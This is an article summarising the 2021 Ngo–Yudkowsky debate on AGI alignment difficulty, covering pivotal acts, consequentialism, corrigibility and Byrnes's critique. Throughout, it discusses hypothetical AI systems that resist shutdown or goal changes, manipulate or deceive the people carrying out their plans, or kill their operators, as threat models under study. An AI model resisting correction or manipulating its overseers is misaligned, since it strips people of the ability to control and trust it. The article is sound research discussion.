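# The Ngo–Yudkowsky conversations of 2021 on the difficulty of AI alignment

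## Who took part, and the question they argued about

In September and October 2021, two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated in a chatroom how hard it will be to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the range of intellectual work that humans can. Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky thought humanity was far from being on track to do this in time. Ngo was unsure how hard the problem would be, but thought the evidence from the previous decade suggested it would be easier rather than harder.

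Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and took its present name in 2013. MIRI listed Ngo among the participants as "now at OpenAI", the company that had built GPT-3, the language model both men repeatedly used as an example. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, moderated.

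MIRI created the chatroom to work through its disagreements about AGI with Ngo, staff of Open Philanthropy (a large funder of AI safety work) and others in the field. From 2018 to 2020 it had focused mostly on its own research and spent little time comparing views with outsiders. The mood at MIRI was bleak. In early September, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky told an invited, anonymous audience that the situation looked "incredibly grim". He said the problem was technical, and that better coordination between AI projects would save nobody unless someone also learned to align a powerful system. He wrote that he did not know whether the talks with Ngo would help, but that trying seemed better than "to go on saying nothing".

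The two talked live on 5, 8 and 14 September. After each of the first two sessions Ngo wrote a summary of both sides, and on 12 September Soares added several pages of notes. Ngo had spent much of the debate questioning Yudkowsky, so on 25 September he shared a document setting out more of his own positions, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. The last of their talks was on 4 October. MIRI's index of the series also lists other exchanges from the same weeks, including long debates between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, over how suddenly AGI would arrive.

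Publication took longer. The first log, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), covers the talks of 5 and 8 September. It went up on 15 November 2021, going by the list of posts on GreaterWrong (2021), a mirror of the forum LessWrong. The rest followed in stages. Ngo's write-up and the 4 October talk came near the end of the series, which MIRI finished releasing on 28 February 2022, and several participants took questions from readers on 2 March. (The closing log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), also carries the date 2 March on MIRI's own blog, two days after it appeared on the forums.)

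### What the format did to the argument

The logs are close to a complete record. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited them for the series page, *2021 MIRI Conversations*. He and his colleagues corrected typos, moved a few messages so that replies appeared next to the messages they answered, and removed the names of people who preferred not to be named. The sessions ran in blocks of about 90 minutes, with a meal break between blocks. The first session ended at 11:30 p.m. Ngo's time.

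Ngo came for answers, but Yudkowsky arrived with guesses about where an optimist's reasoning would go wrong and used Ngo's opening questions to test them. On rereading the logs, Yudkowsky conceded that he looked evasive in the early parts, and he thought the conversation would have gone better if both had begun by stating their positions. The early logs contain far more of Yudkowsky's view, and of objections to it, than of Ngo's, which matters when weighing the two cases. Some of Yudkowsky's material was also hard to convey by chat. He believed that people learn to see certain general patterns only by working through many examples, and he told Ngo more than once that he had not found the exercises that would teach them. He therefore responded to some of Ngo's most direct questions with an analogy or put off answering them.

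The shared documents worked better. Ngo wrote his summaries in Google Docs, and Yudkowsky objected to particular words in the margin. When Ngo summarized him as saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky answered that this was "literally declaring for lying down and dying". Ngo tried "will be very far from adequate", and Yudkowsky objected again, because "will" still made it an unconditional prediction. They settled on "very far from adequate on our current trajectory". Many of the other corrections were similar. Yudkowsky was predicting what would happen if people carried on roughly as they were, and he left open the possibility that somebody would find a method he had not thought of.

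Soares kept time, asked for paraphrases and tried to identify the cruxes, the points on which a change of mind would change a person's wider view. He openly shared Yudkowsky's expectations and used most of his notes to restate Yudkowsky's argument more clearly. But he also asked his own side to concede that "you can't" is a fair enough summary when Yudkowsky says people don't get a safety property for free and are not on course to have the time to get it.

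Yudkowsky put a request at the top of the published log, dated 6 November, because summarisers had made further mistakes. He asked people not to call any idea, point or argument of his "main", "key" or "primary". He wanted them to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is", and to describe a "main scenario" as a hypothetical he sketched in a conversation in September 2021. He explained that he argues about whatever the other person is stuck on. In earlier years that was often whether superintelligence is possible at all, but with people close to Open Philanthropy it was something else. The space an idea takes up in a log therefore suggests what the other person found hard to accept, and any claim about what is central to Yudkowsky's thinking is a guess.

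Ngo drafted a sentence calling consequentialism "the core concept" that people have trouble grasping, and Yudkowsky asked him to call it "a concept, which some people have had trouble grasping". Ngo replied that the idea had kept coming up throughout their first debate, and asked what role it played if it was not central. Soares answered that Yudkowsky regards it as something like an obvious background fact. Yudkowsky's wording is more accurate, but it makes it harder to tell which of his claims he could give up and still be as pessimistic.

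### The vocabulary

*Consequentialism* in these talks is not the moral theory. It means selecting actions or plans by the outcomes they lead to. One of Yudkowsky's small-scale examples is a cat after a mouse: change the surroundings and the cat moves differently, yet it still tends to end up with the mouse. *Expected utility* puts numbers on the idea. For each possible outcome $o$ of an action $a$, multiply the outcome's value by its probability, then add up the results:

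$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, getting soaked has a utility of −10, and the nuisance of carrying an umbrella has a utility of −2. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of −3 and taking it has an expected utility of −2, so taking it is the better choice.

*Coherence* means that the parts of an agent's behaviour do not work against one another. Yudkowsky's example of incoherence is a trader who trades five apples for something on Monday, swaps it for two oranges on Tuesday, then swaps the oranges for four apples. The trader has lost an apple and gained nothing. Theorems in decision theory connect coherence to the formula above. They show that, given some further assumptions, an agent that never loses out in such ways acts as if it maximised expected utility for some set of values.

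Ngo used *agency* to mean having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. A founder who spends ten years building a company shows a lot of agency, while being very good at pub quizzes doesn't require it. *Corrigibility* means that an AI lets humans correct it, redirect it or shut it down without resisting, as a good taxi driver turns round when the passenger changes their mind.

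*Generalisation* is how far something learned in training carries over to situations unlike the training. A person who learned to drive in a red car can drive a blue one. Yudkowsky thought that humans rely on *deep problem-solving patterns*, ways of reasoning that are learned on one hard task and also work on very different ones. Someone who has learned to find the fault in a bicycle by ruling out causes one at a time can do the same with a boiler. He thought GPT-3 relied on *shallow patterns*, memorised regularities that work on inputs close to the training data and fail on less similar ones. *Recursive self-improvement* is an AI improving its own design, which makes it better at the next improvement. A machinist does this more slowly when using a lathe to cut parts for a more accurate lathe.

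### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky set out his frame within ten minutes of the start on 5 September. He supposed that AGI becomes possible and that its builders could then scale it to a dangerously superhuman level, for instance by running it on more hardware. In the best case, with many social problems already solved, he expected 3 months to 2 years in which only a very few actors have AGI and can choose not to scale it that far, before the know-how spreads. In the early September chat he had sketched how this might go: DeepMind gets there first, someone else steals the code or catches up within a year or so, and a couple of years later it starts to reach intelligence agencies, Facebook's AI lab and hobbyists, until one of them scales up an unaligned system and everyone dies.

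On this view, while few people have AGI, one of them has to use it to perform a *pivotal act*, which is something that prevents anyone from later destroying the world with AI. The act has to be one that needs AGI, because Yudkowsky knew of none that humans could already do unaided. The task is then to find, among the acts strong enough to work, the one that is least dangerous and easiest to align an AI to perform.

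Yudkowsky used the phrase "melt all GPUs" to indicate how strong that is. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that train and run most large AI models. In the example, an AGI builds microscopic machines that copy themselves in the open air and do nothing except destroy those chips. Yudkowsky said explicitly that he did not intend this. The machines would have to cope with all the complications of the outside world, which would take a great deal of alignment work. He had an easier act in mind but did not name it, and it too was outside the range of things that people will consider in politics. The GPU example let him discuss the power required without defending a real proposal. In the comments under the log, one reader asked why aligning such machines should be much harder than making a self-driving car, and another pointed out that the thing to align is the AI that builds them.

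Much of the later argument depends on how capable an AI must be before its help is enough. Yudkowsky did not disclose the act he had in mind, so nobody can check the answer against it.

Ngo had a different worry about the framing. Late in the first session, Yudkowsky suggested asking a wise optimist what knowledge, rather than ignorance, tells them that alignment should be doable. Ngo called this a fair point, but said the problem seemed to come from the pivotal-act framing, "which builds in doom by default". He did not elaborate, but a natural reading is that if the world ends unless someone performs one drastic act, anyone who cannot name that act loses the argument, even if many less dramatic things might go right.

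The frame also depends on a contested forecast. Yudkowsky mostly expected less than five years between AGI of about human level and AGI that would destroy the world if someone increased its power. Christiano, in his own part of the series, expected something like existing technology to grow more powerful steadily and predictably over decades, which makes a brief period in which a few actors decide everyone's fate less likely.

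Yudkowsky offered to argue about the frame if Ngo thought it was a crux. Yudkowsky said it was a crux for him, since many people are optimistic because they suppose that less dangerous uses of AGI could save the world. Ngo preferred to work within the frame "for current purposes". His intuitions about pivotal acts were not very specific, he was uncertain about the geopolitics, and he later added that public claims in that area were more sensitive for him to make. He thought he had more to contribute on how minds work. This choice kept the first two talks on one subject, but they mostly did not examine Yudkowsky's premise about what the world needs from AGI.

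Ngo agreed at the start that it seems very difficult for humans to align arbitrarily capable AIs. But he doubted that humans would have to do this, since at some point AIs would be doing most of the work. He argued that if AI gets very good at alignment research before it gets good at seizing power, people need to align only the earlier, less dangerous systems, which can then help align their successors. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to do such research would already be among the most dangerous kinds to build. In the third talk, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains* (2021), Soares suggested that one crux was whether to expect "a longish regime of pre-scary cognition", long enough for people to study such systems and learn how to align the scary kind before it arrived. Ngo thought there would probably be such a period. Yudkowsky expected it to be short, and doubted that anything built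 during it could perform the act that was needed.

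## Yudkowsky's case: a plan strong enough to work is dangerous

Yudkowsky worried that, because of the structure of hard problems, an AI that could perform a pivotal act would be dangerous even if it only answered questions. Early in the first session, Ngo suggested that AIs that solve intellectual problems might be safer than AIs that act in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output affects the world, and that calling the work "intellectual" does not change what a powerful system can cause with it.

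He described that structure in deliberately bland words, because he thought his usual terms had confused people. A system considers possible inputs to the world, such as actions or plans. For each one it works out what would follow, and it scores the result. Then it outputs an input with a high score. If $x$ is a possible plan, $R(x)$ the result of following it and $S$ the score, the system is looking for

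$$x^* = \arg\max_x S(R(x))$$

or at least for a plan that scores nearly as well. A satnav does this with roads: $x$ is a route, $R(x)$ is an arrival time, and earlier times score higher. It is harmless because it considers nothing but routes. An AI that has to design new machines for the open world needs a far wider choice of actions and a far richer model of results, and some of the high-scoring plans may be ones its makers would hate.

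One alternative is an AI that follows rules. Ngo proposed that something like deontology, acting by rules rather than by outcomes, is a fairly natural way for minds to work. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. He argued that the world is complicated, so even a simple goal takes complicated behaviour to reach. A hunter-gatherer can work out that behaviour as the need arises, but a rulebook that did as well would need an unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that". Ngo agreed, and said his original claim had been far too general. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, added that people like other agents to follow rules because rule-followers are easier to trust, and that they accept some loss of competence in return. Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with this, since it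 implies that rules reduce competence but not that the loss is always too great.

### The cat and the outcome pump

On 8 September Ngo asked where in an animal this searching happens. He said the visual cortex does impressive work, but seems to do it by recognising patterns rather than trying out possibilities. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that no animal is only a visual cortex, and the cat as a whole still ends up with the mouse. He warned against inspecting the cat's brain neuron by neuron for the part responsible. When a cat misses a mouse, he explained, small adjustments happen all over its brain, and next time it draws on the adjusted patterns. Looking up those patterns need not involve a search at that moment. They all direct the cat towards the mouse because earlier misses tuned them that way, through a process that evolution built. Humans also search explicitly, by imagining plans,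 which Yudkowsky thought was part of the reason humans have spaceships and cats don't.

His other example is the *outcome pump*, an imaginary time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to a set result, such as more paperclips. The idea came from an unpublished time-travel story he wrote in the early 2000s, in which history had to be consistent, so the traveller's trip had to bring about exactly the events that led to it. The loop ended up killing the people who built the time machine, since they would have stopped the traveller from going if they had lived. The outcome pump has no beliefs or wishes, but it might still emit instructions for tiny machines that kill its programmers if that leads to more paperclips. Whether it does depends on facts about the world, not on the machine's character.

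Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to find any strategy that humans can see. If people can think of a way to get a certain number of paperclips, they should expect the AI to get at least that many. He did not think it would be as powerful as a time machine, which could pick the winning ticket in a truly random lottery. Tallinn wrote afterwards that he had not understood what the time machine metaphor added. Yudkowsky replied that it was for people who make a superficial change to a cognitive system and then suppose that it is no longer a consequentialist.

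The outcome pump is a good argument that a system can be dangerous without wanting anything. But its search is unlimited by stipulation, so it can't show that a real AI's search would be. Ngo asked why a strong search is unlikely to have limits or blind spots, and why training should produce general searchers more often than other systems that score well. Yudkowsky answered that it depends on how hard one optimises. Some problems are difficult because they contain many subproblems, and an easy way to solve them all is with patterns that overlap and fit together. He expected most training methods to find such patterns before finding a separate solution for each subproblem. This is a prediction about training, and neither the cat nor the outcome pump gives it much support.

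### A planner for imagined situations

Ngo then tried to describe a strong planner that would be safe. His first version wrote its plans down for humans to read instead of carrying them out. Yudkowsky asked how it would select the plans. If training rewards plans that people approve, the system is searching for ways to get approval, which is also an outcome. If a superintelligence designed nanomachines, he saw no obvious gain in safety from having people retype its DNA sequences into an email before they reached the laboratory. He called a planning system that wasn't consequentialist "nonwet water", because a plan is a path through time to some result.

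In the second version, the AI receives a goal and a description of a hypothetical situation, and outputs a plan that would reach the goal from there. Ngo thought this differed from an agent trying to achieve goals in its own situation. Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be somewhat safer, though not safe. It would have to care only about imagined situations, and training might not produce that. Its plans might also contain things that would kill the operators in both the imagined situation and the real one. He added that the same planner, with nothing inside it changed, would become the dangerous system if it were given the actual world as its hypothetical. Soares objected on behalf of other readers that the planner still only describes plans, whereas the frightening kind of AI executes them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference, but said a single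 line of code outside the planner could remove it.

How much of the difference remains depends on how the planner scores its plans. If it assumes that someone will carry out each plan as written, it gains nothing by misleading the reader, and the danger is in what the plan contains. If it scores plans by what will happen once the text appears on the screen, it also considers how the reader will react, and a persuasive lie can outscore an honest plan. Ngo was hoping for the first kind. He later summarised his view by saying that such an AI does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist, since it doesn't use its problem-solving skill to choose what to say. The exercise doesn't remove this distinction, but the distinction is little reassurance if the plan is too complicated for anyone to check.

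Ngo also suggested training the AI to output only a short, high-level description of its plan. Yudkowsky wrote a one-line program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world, and pointed out that it was perfectly safe. He said the danger depends on how hard the AI has to work to find the plan. He asked why nobody had already come up with a short plan that people could follow to save the world, if one existed.

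Ngo conceded that one can say little about how extremely capable systems do their work, so one has to reason from the work itself. But he was asking about systems only somewhat more capable than humans, and whether training could make one spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system which is designing nanotechnology and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. The share would have to be so small that the system never finishes the thought. If the design took the equivalent of 10,000 hours of expert thinking, 1% would be 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. He also doubted that an AI would divide its thoughts into a part people like and a part they don't. For a paperclip-making time machine, bending wire and deceiving the person next to it are both outputs that lead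 to paperclips.

This rebuts the 1% figure, but it less clearly answers Ngo's underlying question of whether training could shift the balance. If it can, the share might fall well below 1%. Yudkowsky did not claim this was impossible. When Ngo summarised him as saying that no training regime would produce the 99-to-1 split, Yudkowsky narrowed the claim to the regimes people come up with first, in the months or couple of years before somebody else destroys the world.

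### Soares: the consequentialism is in the plan

Soares suspected that Ngo was looking for consequentialism in the thinker, while Yudkowsky saw it in what the thinker produces. His notes of 12 September therefore begin with a plan and ignore where it came from. Most plans for becoming rich and admired by founding a Silicon Valley company fail, but Soares imagines one that succeeds virtually every time anyone follows it, whatever obstacles arise. Such a plan must contain ways of noticing trouble and getting back on course, perhaps including superhumanly good methods for finding and exploiting competitors' psychological weak points. Soares concluded that the plan is frightening whatever its source, because its methods for staying on course would work equally well for other goals.

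Yudkowsky expected the objection that nobody would ask an AI for one complete plan, and that people and the AI would replan together as events unfolded. He answered that "keep replanning with the AI" is itself a plan in this sense, and is dangerous for the same reason if it reliably gets its result against opposition.

The next step in the argument was that a plan works only to the extent that its parts work together. Soares thought that if someone forced a detailed plan for saving the world out of a large language model, the plan would ignore circumstances, call for impossible actions and include steps that undid one another. He illustrated the last fault with a version of Yudkowsky's fruit trader. One part of a plan trades 5 oranges for 2 apples, and another part trades 2 apples for 4 oranges. Each round loses one orange, so someone who starts with 20 oranges has 4 oranges and no apples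 after 16 rounds, and can't trade again.

Let $a$ be the value of an apple and $o$ the value of an orange, and suppose for simplicity that these stay fixed. The first trade is worth making only if $2a \ge 5o$, and the second only if $4o \ge 2a$. Together they require

$$4o \ge 2a \ge 5o$$

which is impossible if oranges are worth anything. A plan that keeps to one rate of exchange will leave out at least one of the trades and avoid the loss. Once a plan has no waste of this kind, it looks as though a single consistent set of preferences governs it. Soares thought of effectiveness and consequentialism as two descriptions of the same thing. He compared this to drawing a map of a maze, which comes out accurate only so far as the process that draws it responds to evidence about where the walls are.

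Yudkowsky had compared the parts of an effective plan to photons in a laser, which all travel in step. Soares used this image to explain why corrigibility is difficult, and Yudkowsky called it a "GOOD ANALOGY". A beam that has to hit a small, distant target must be able to refocus in fog and correct for mirrors in its path. Humans act like the fog when they shut an AI down and like a mirror when they change its goals. The AI's makers want its plan to overcome every other disturbance but give way to these two.

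Yudkowsky used the image to convey that corrigibility conflicts with what makes a plan powerful, and is not merely something that training fails to supply. He also cited a workshop where a roomful of people spent several days looking for a description of a system that lets humans shut it down and doesn't steer them into doing so. Others in the room found a flaw in every proposal. Researchers outside MIRI sometimes published solutions, but he said that MIRI had already considered these and rejected them as unable to scale to powerful agents. In one kind of example he gave, a system that learns only from situations it has been in doesn't learn to avoid shutdowns, because nobody updates it on them. This is a poor test because such a system cannot imagine a shutdown in advance. The workshop is harder to assess because Yudkowsky did not describe the failed proposals in the log.

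Soares qualified the argument by noting that the theorems behind it imply only that an effective plan points in some direction, not which one. He added that someone who understood minds well enough could build one whose plans always failed at a chosen task, such as resisting shutdown, but he didn't expect this to happen without deliberate effort. He guessed that Ngo might accept all of this and still deny that saving the world requires anything as focused as a laser.

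### Self-improvement and the missing predictions

Towards the end of the 8 September session, Ngo said that Yudkowsky's claims about consequentialism "defer too much to one very high-level abstraction", and that Yudkowsky's old claims about recursive self-improvement had gone wrong in a similar way. In 2008 Yudkowsky had debated the economist Robin Hanson about how fast AI would advance, and had argued at length from AI's ability to improve itself. AI then advanced a great deal without improving itself, largely because researchers put far more computing power into training. Yudkowsky first replied that when someone uses an abstraction correctly, a person who hasn't grasped it might think they are trusting it too much.

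When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 14 September, Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer and admitted a different mistake. He still believed what he had said about AI that is already capable enough to improve itself, but he had focused on an interesting way for capabilities to grow, and on the best answer to Hanson, and so had missed a duller way that came first. He compared this to a company that worries about how its app will cope with a million users and then can't hire enough programmers to build the app.

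Ngo replied that such an argument relies on an unstated premise, that nothing else will come along and make it irrelevant, and that the argument is incorrect once the premise is included. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said one lesson was to state such premises aloud. Ngo then said that getting from Yudkowsky's claims about consequentialism to extinction requires the same premise, which is less secure because AI might undergo another surprising revolution, even if nobody can tell what it will be. Yudkowsky thought he had already allowed for this by talking about "miracles". Ngo had taken the word to mean events of negligible probability, but Yudkowsky meant surprises that people should prepare for. Yudkowsky put the chance that one would save humanity at less than 10%, largely because people seemed so unprepared to make use of it. Ngo said he was now much less confident about how far they disagreed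 on AI cognition.

The comparison with self-improvement is a good reason to be less certain but a weaker reason to be hopeful, because the surprise of the 2010s brought powerful AI closer. Yudkowsky was also right that anyone who expects the next surprise to help in one particular way needs a separate argument for that.

Ngo also asked what successful predictions anyone had made with expected utility theory. Yudkowsky offered the Apollo programme, in which creatures that evolution had selected for running around the savannah went to the moon. Ngo replied that he was asking for predictions, not general evidence for the idea. Yudkowsky said there were few new ones, because people usually already expected the same things from common sense. He compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Nobody finds this impressive, but without evolutionary psychology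 there is no reason why people shouldn't have evolved to want to roll down hills instead. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others, think some possibilities are likelier than others, and combine the two when they act. It also predicts that people will look for a way round a regulation that stops them from making money.

Ngo objected that any theory can account for what people already know. Yudkowsky said this was true only of people who derive the theory's predictions incorrectly, and Ngo pointed out that they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived his correctly. Ngo expected a deep theory to explain things in unexpected areas, as probability theory had done with, for example, the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that by this standard he could cite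 every algorithm that uses expected utility, such as those for optimal stopping (deciding when to stop looking and take what is on offer), though he thought such a claim would be too easy to make. Ngo found these examples better than nothing but still unsatisfying.

Yudkowsky said he would love to have detailed predictions, but that there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans. He argued that people who refuse to apply a theory to these examples end up relying on other, unstated theories. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and walks that way, less confidently than if he had a map. Ngo replied that he thought people were less lost than Yudkowsky believed, so it was worth discussing the weaknesses of the theory that implied they were lost.

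Soares felt that some of Ngo's points had not been understood, and on 18 September he wrote out a sharper version. It contrasted two hypotheses. The first is that intelligence has a deeply general core that will matter in practice. The second is that there is no such core, or people won't find it, or the important events will happen before they do. In Soares's version, deep learning and GPT-3 look like evidence for the second, and Yudkowsky's confidence seems to come from the claim that anything able to do decently good work is close to being dangerous. This claim is much stronger than saying that sufficiently smart systems are coherent, because it has to hold for the least capable system that can make a difference. A few theories are so general that people can apply them almost anywhere. Conservation of momentum, for example, works for both tennis balls and trains, provided one accounts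 for the push against the Earth. But such theories have many surprising applications, and consequentialism does not seem to.

Soares doubted that Yudkowsky was relying so heavily on the concept. He thought Yudkowsky's confidence came more from concrete cases: every plan for saving the world that people could describe in detail was close to dangerous, and the safe plans wouldn't save it. He imagined Ngo answering that these cases assume a world much like the present one, whereas the decisive period may look very different. Soares's version seems the fairest statement of the problem. Everyday behaviour is good evidence that capable agents weigh outcomes by value and likelihood, but it is little evidence of how capable an AI must be before weighing outcomes this way makes it dangerous.

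### Byrnes: preferences about more than the future

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes questioned a different step. He agreed that powerful AGIs will have preferences about the distant future, and he criticised people who hope to build one without any. But he did not see why an AGI should have no other preferences.

His example was a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back, and so on. If the customer cares about which pizza they end up with, they are wasting money. But perhaps they don't care about pizza and enjoy making the waiter run to and from the kitchen, in which case they are buying cheap entertainment. Byrnes took the general point from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher: if an agent's preferences can cover the whole course of events, any behaviour at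 all could be the best way to satisfy them. Let $s_0, \dots, s_T$ be the successive states of the world and $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$ the agent's actions. The usual argument supposes that utility depends on how things end up, $U(s_T)$, whereas Byrnes allowed it to depend on everything that happens along the way:

$$U(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$$

Similarly, Soares's fruit trader need not be incoherent if the trader likes haggling. So the argument that an effective AI will resist correction requires a further assumption about what the AI cares about.

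Byrnes sketched an AI that makes paperclips and rates each plan on how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", then combines the two ratings, perhaps as a weighted average. With equal weights, a plan that scores 10 for paperclips and 0 for control averages 5, and loses to a plan that scores 6 and 9. For this to be safe, the paperclip score needs a ceiling, because otherwise enough paperclips would outweigh any loss of control. The word "remain" is important because an AI could make sure that humans *end up* in control by disempowering them now and restoring their power much later.

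Byrnes thought such an AI would not remove the second preference from itself, since a plan to do so would score very badly for control, though he left open what might happen by accident. He also thought that getting an AI to learn the concept of control reliably and apply it in strange situations was a hard, unsolved problem. An AI that cared only about paperclips would make more of them, but he did not think having mixed preferences would stop an AI from doing original research or inventing things, since humans have mixed preferences and invented rocket engines.

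Commenters on the post challenged both Byrnes's history and his proposal. One reader pointed out that earlier papers on corrigibility, including MIRI's, had already defined utility over whole histories, so it was wrong to blame their difficulties on a restriction to future states. Byrnes admitted he had not read one of those papers. In a much later reply, a reader argued that his sketch was too vague to test and that he should define "the humans remain in control" mathematically in a toy world. This reader guessed that MIRI had tried something very similar and found it hard, and worried that if the concept was incoherent, a powerful optimiser would exploit the gaps until only the preference about paperclips had any effect on the long-term result.

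Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalise loose concepts that stretch over time, such as going to a football game, although human brains plainly use them. He said he had been rebutting an argument that this line of research was doomed, not presenting a plan that would work. By then he had become somewhat more sceptical of the approach.

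## Ngo's case: AI could do the needed work without pursuing goals of its own

Ngo thought an AI might understand the world far better than people do while having little agency, so his hope did not depend on giving a powerful AI the right mixture of preferences. In his summary of the first session, he said that AIs will probably be strongly superhuman at understanding the world and at narrower work such as alignment research before they are strongly superhuman at seeking power. The gap between these abilities only had to be wide enough for people to get the work done.

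In his first conversation with Yudkowsky, on 5 September, Ngo argued mostly from the differences between evolution and AI training. Human ancestors had to survive all day in a harsh environment, and nothing rewarded them for solving maths problems. Genes also carry very little of what parents have learned, so each child must learn about the world afresh, which favours people who can cope with unfamiliar tasks. Ngo thought this "genomic bottleneck" made humans more agentic than they would otherwise be, and Yudkowsky said that seemed indisputable.

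Ngo concluded that it should be much easier to build an AI that is as good at science as Einstein than one that is equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but thought that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how far they can push the first without getting the second. Ngo replied that ignorance also biases people the other way, because they lump abilities together until they know the separate mechanisms. Yudkowsky accepted that too, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

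Ngo argued that an AI may lack traits that its training doesn't reward. He imagined an AI that learns to do experiments lasting a few hours or days. It reasons well about the data, but after a week or a month it forgets what it is doing, because nobody trained it to have a long-term memory. It might lack self-awareness for the same reason. Yudkowsky said he would also limit how much an AI can attend to at once, and raise the limit slowly, though he didn't think such tactics would make a pivotal act safe. He warned that an AI can exceed such limits. As he recalled, researchers trained a language model called Transformer-XL on about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and it could then handle about 4,000.

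Ngo also cited GPT-3, which could do some reasoning without being very agentic. He said he would be significantly less optimistic if language models had needed training on tasks in complex environments before they could reason at all.

### Red cars, blue cars and a ladder of tasks

Yudkowsky replied that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is far from being able to drive blue ones. Training on red cars finds patterns that also work for blue cars, whether or not anyone wants that. Developers can try to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but it will still be able to. He thought a system that could drive only red cars was possible, but that training was unlikely to find it first.

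The analogy clarifies the claim, but it holds only if the tasks are similar enough, which is the point in dispute. Paint makes no difference to driving, but taking over the world seems to require abilities that proving a theorem does not, such as predicting how people will react. So the two men discussed specific kinds of work, and they disagreed more as the work came closer to taking action.

Yudkowsky conceded most about theorem-proving. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. In that case, he said, a plausible way to save the world would be to build a shallow mind that memorised a huge number of proof patterns and searched very deeply. Human mathematicians pursue goals, since they prove smaller results on the way to larger ones, so something would have to direct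 the search. But he thought an outer program like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, might do this without being able to reflect on itself. Ngo had in mind a more capable system that understood maths, and perhaps other sciences, more deeply than humans do. Yudkowsky thought an AI trained only on subjects like maths would probably not destroy the world if it was as intelligent as a "village idiot", but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

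Science adds difficulties because people have to understand and judge the answers, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. Ngo replied that modelling the world is a matter of degree, and that a file of results from a particle collider is very different from the sights and sounds perceived through a body. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that only interpreted data it hadn't helped produce would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He still thought training might accidentally produce an AI that did active science, if that was a simple way to do well.

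An AI that designs experiments has to search for set-ups that will produce informative results, so it has to plan. Ngo thought an AI could have a little of this ability, enough for good science but much less than a chief executive needs. Yudkowsky cared less about the amount than about the machinery behind it. He said that asking people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine would be asking about as much as asking for millions. Ngo agreed that the machinery was what mattered, but thought the training data might determine whether an AI had a little of the ability or a lot.

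On 8 September Ngo asked what separates designing nanotechnology from predicting how proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could already do. Yudkowsky thought this might be a crux. If nanotechnology needed no new kind of thinking, people could build it with a successor to AlphaFold that was just as safe. He didn't expect this, but he said a nanoengineer made of shallow patterns, which never learned enough to notice humans, was among the more plausible miracles anyone could specify in advance. Ngo suggested comparing the extra reward such a system would get from modelling humans with the extra reward it would get from becoming a better engineer. Yudkowsky answered that humans developed nuclear power even though reactors had never helped their ancestors reproduce, because the genes that helped with stone tools and scheming turned out to be enough. Ngo thought that happened only because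 each generation had to keep learning new goals. They didn't discuss the point further.

Six days later Ngo and Yudkowsky settled on a more concrete bar. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get an AI to build a system that makes two strawberries, identical down to their cells, and puts them on a plate, without the world ending. The hard part is inventing a whole field of engineering where detailed simulations take too much computing power to run in bulk. Ngo called the bar "pretty reasonable". Yudkowsky's prediction is unusually clear for this debate, but testing it would require building an AI that he thinks would be lethal.

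Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed most about alignment research. Ngo considered it a particularly hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky said its only resemblance to one was that it involves science. He thought using an AI for it would be more dangerous than using one for nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He also thought the approach was circular, because an AI fit to solve alignment for people would already have to be aligned. This is a strong objection to handing over the whole problem and trusting the answer, but a weaker one if the AI does smaller pieces of work that researchers can check, such as finding the flaw in a proposal.

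### Which act would use only the safe ability?

Yudkowsky kept asking what people would do with an AI they had weakened in these ways. If a rock could save the world, he said, he could build "a very safe rock". Besides alignment research, Ngo suggested that an AI might help monitor every potential AGI project, so that the US and China could work on a joint project without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it might scare the most important decision-makers into slowing AI down by producing arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger.

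Yudkowsky thought that governments would never agree to enough monitoring, and that whatever they did agree to would fail once the know-how spread. He also asked why people couldn't arrange the monitoring now, since the AI wasn't contributing much. He equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst domain in which to try to align an AI. That is a good reason not to build an AI that can persuade leaders of anything. It is a weaker objection to persuading them with demonstrations, because other people can repeat an experiment that catches an AI deceiving its makers.

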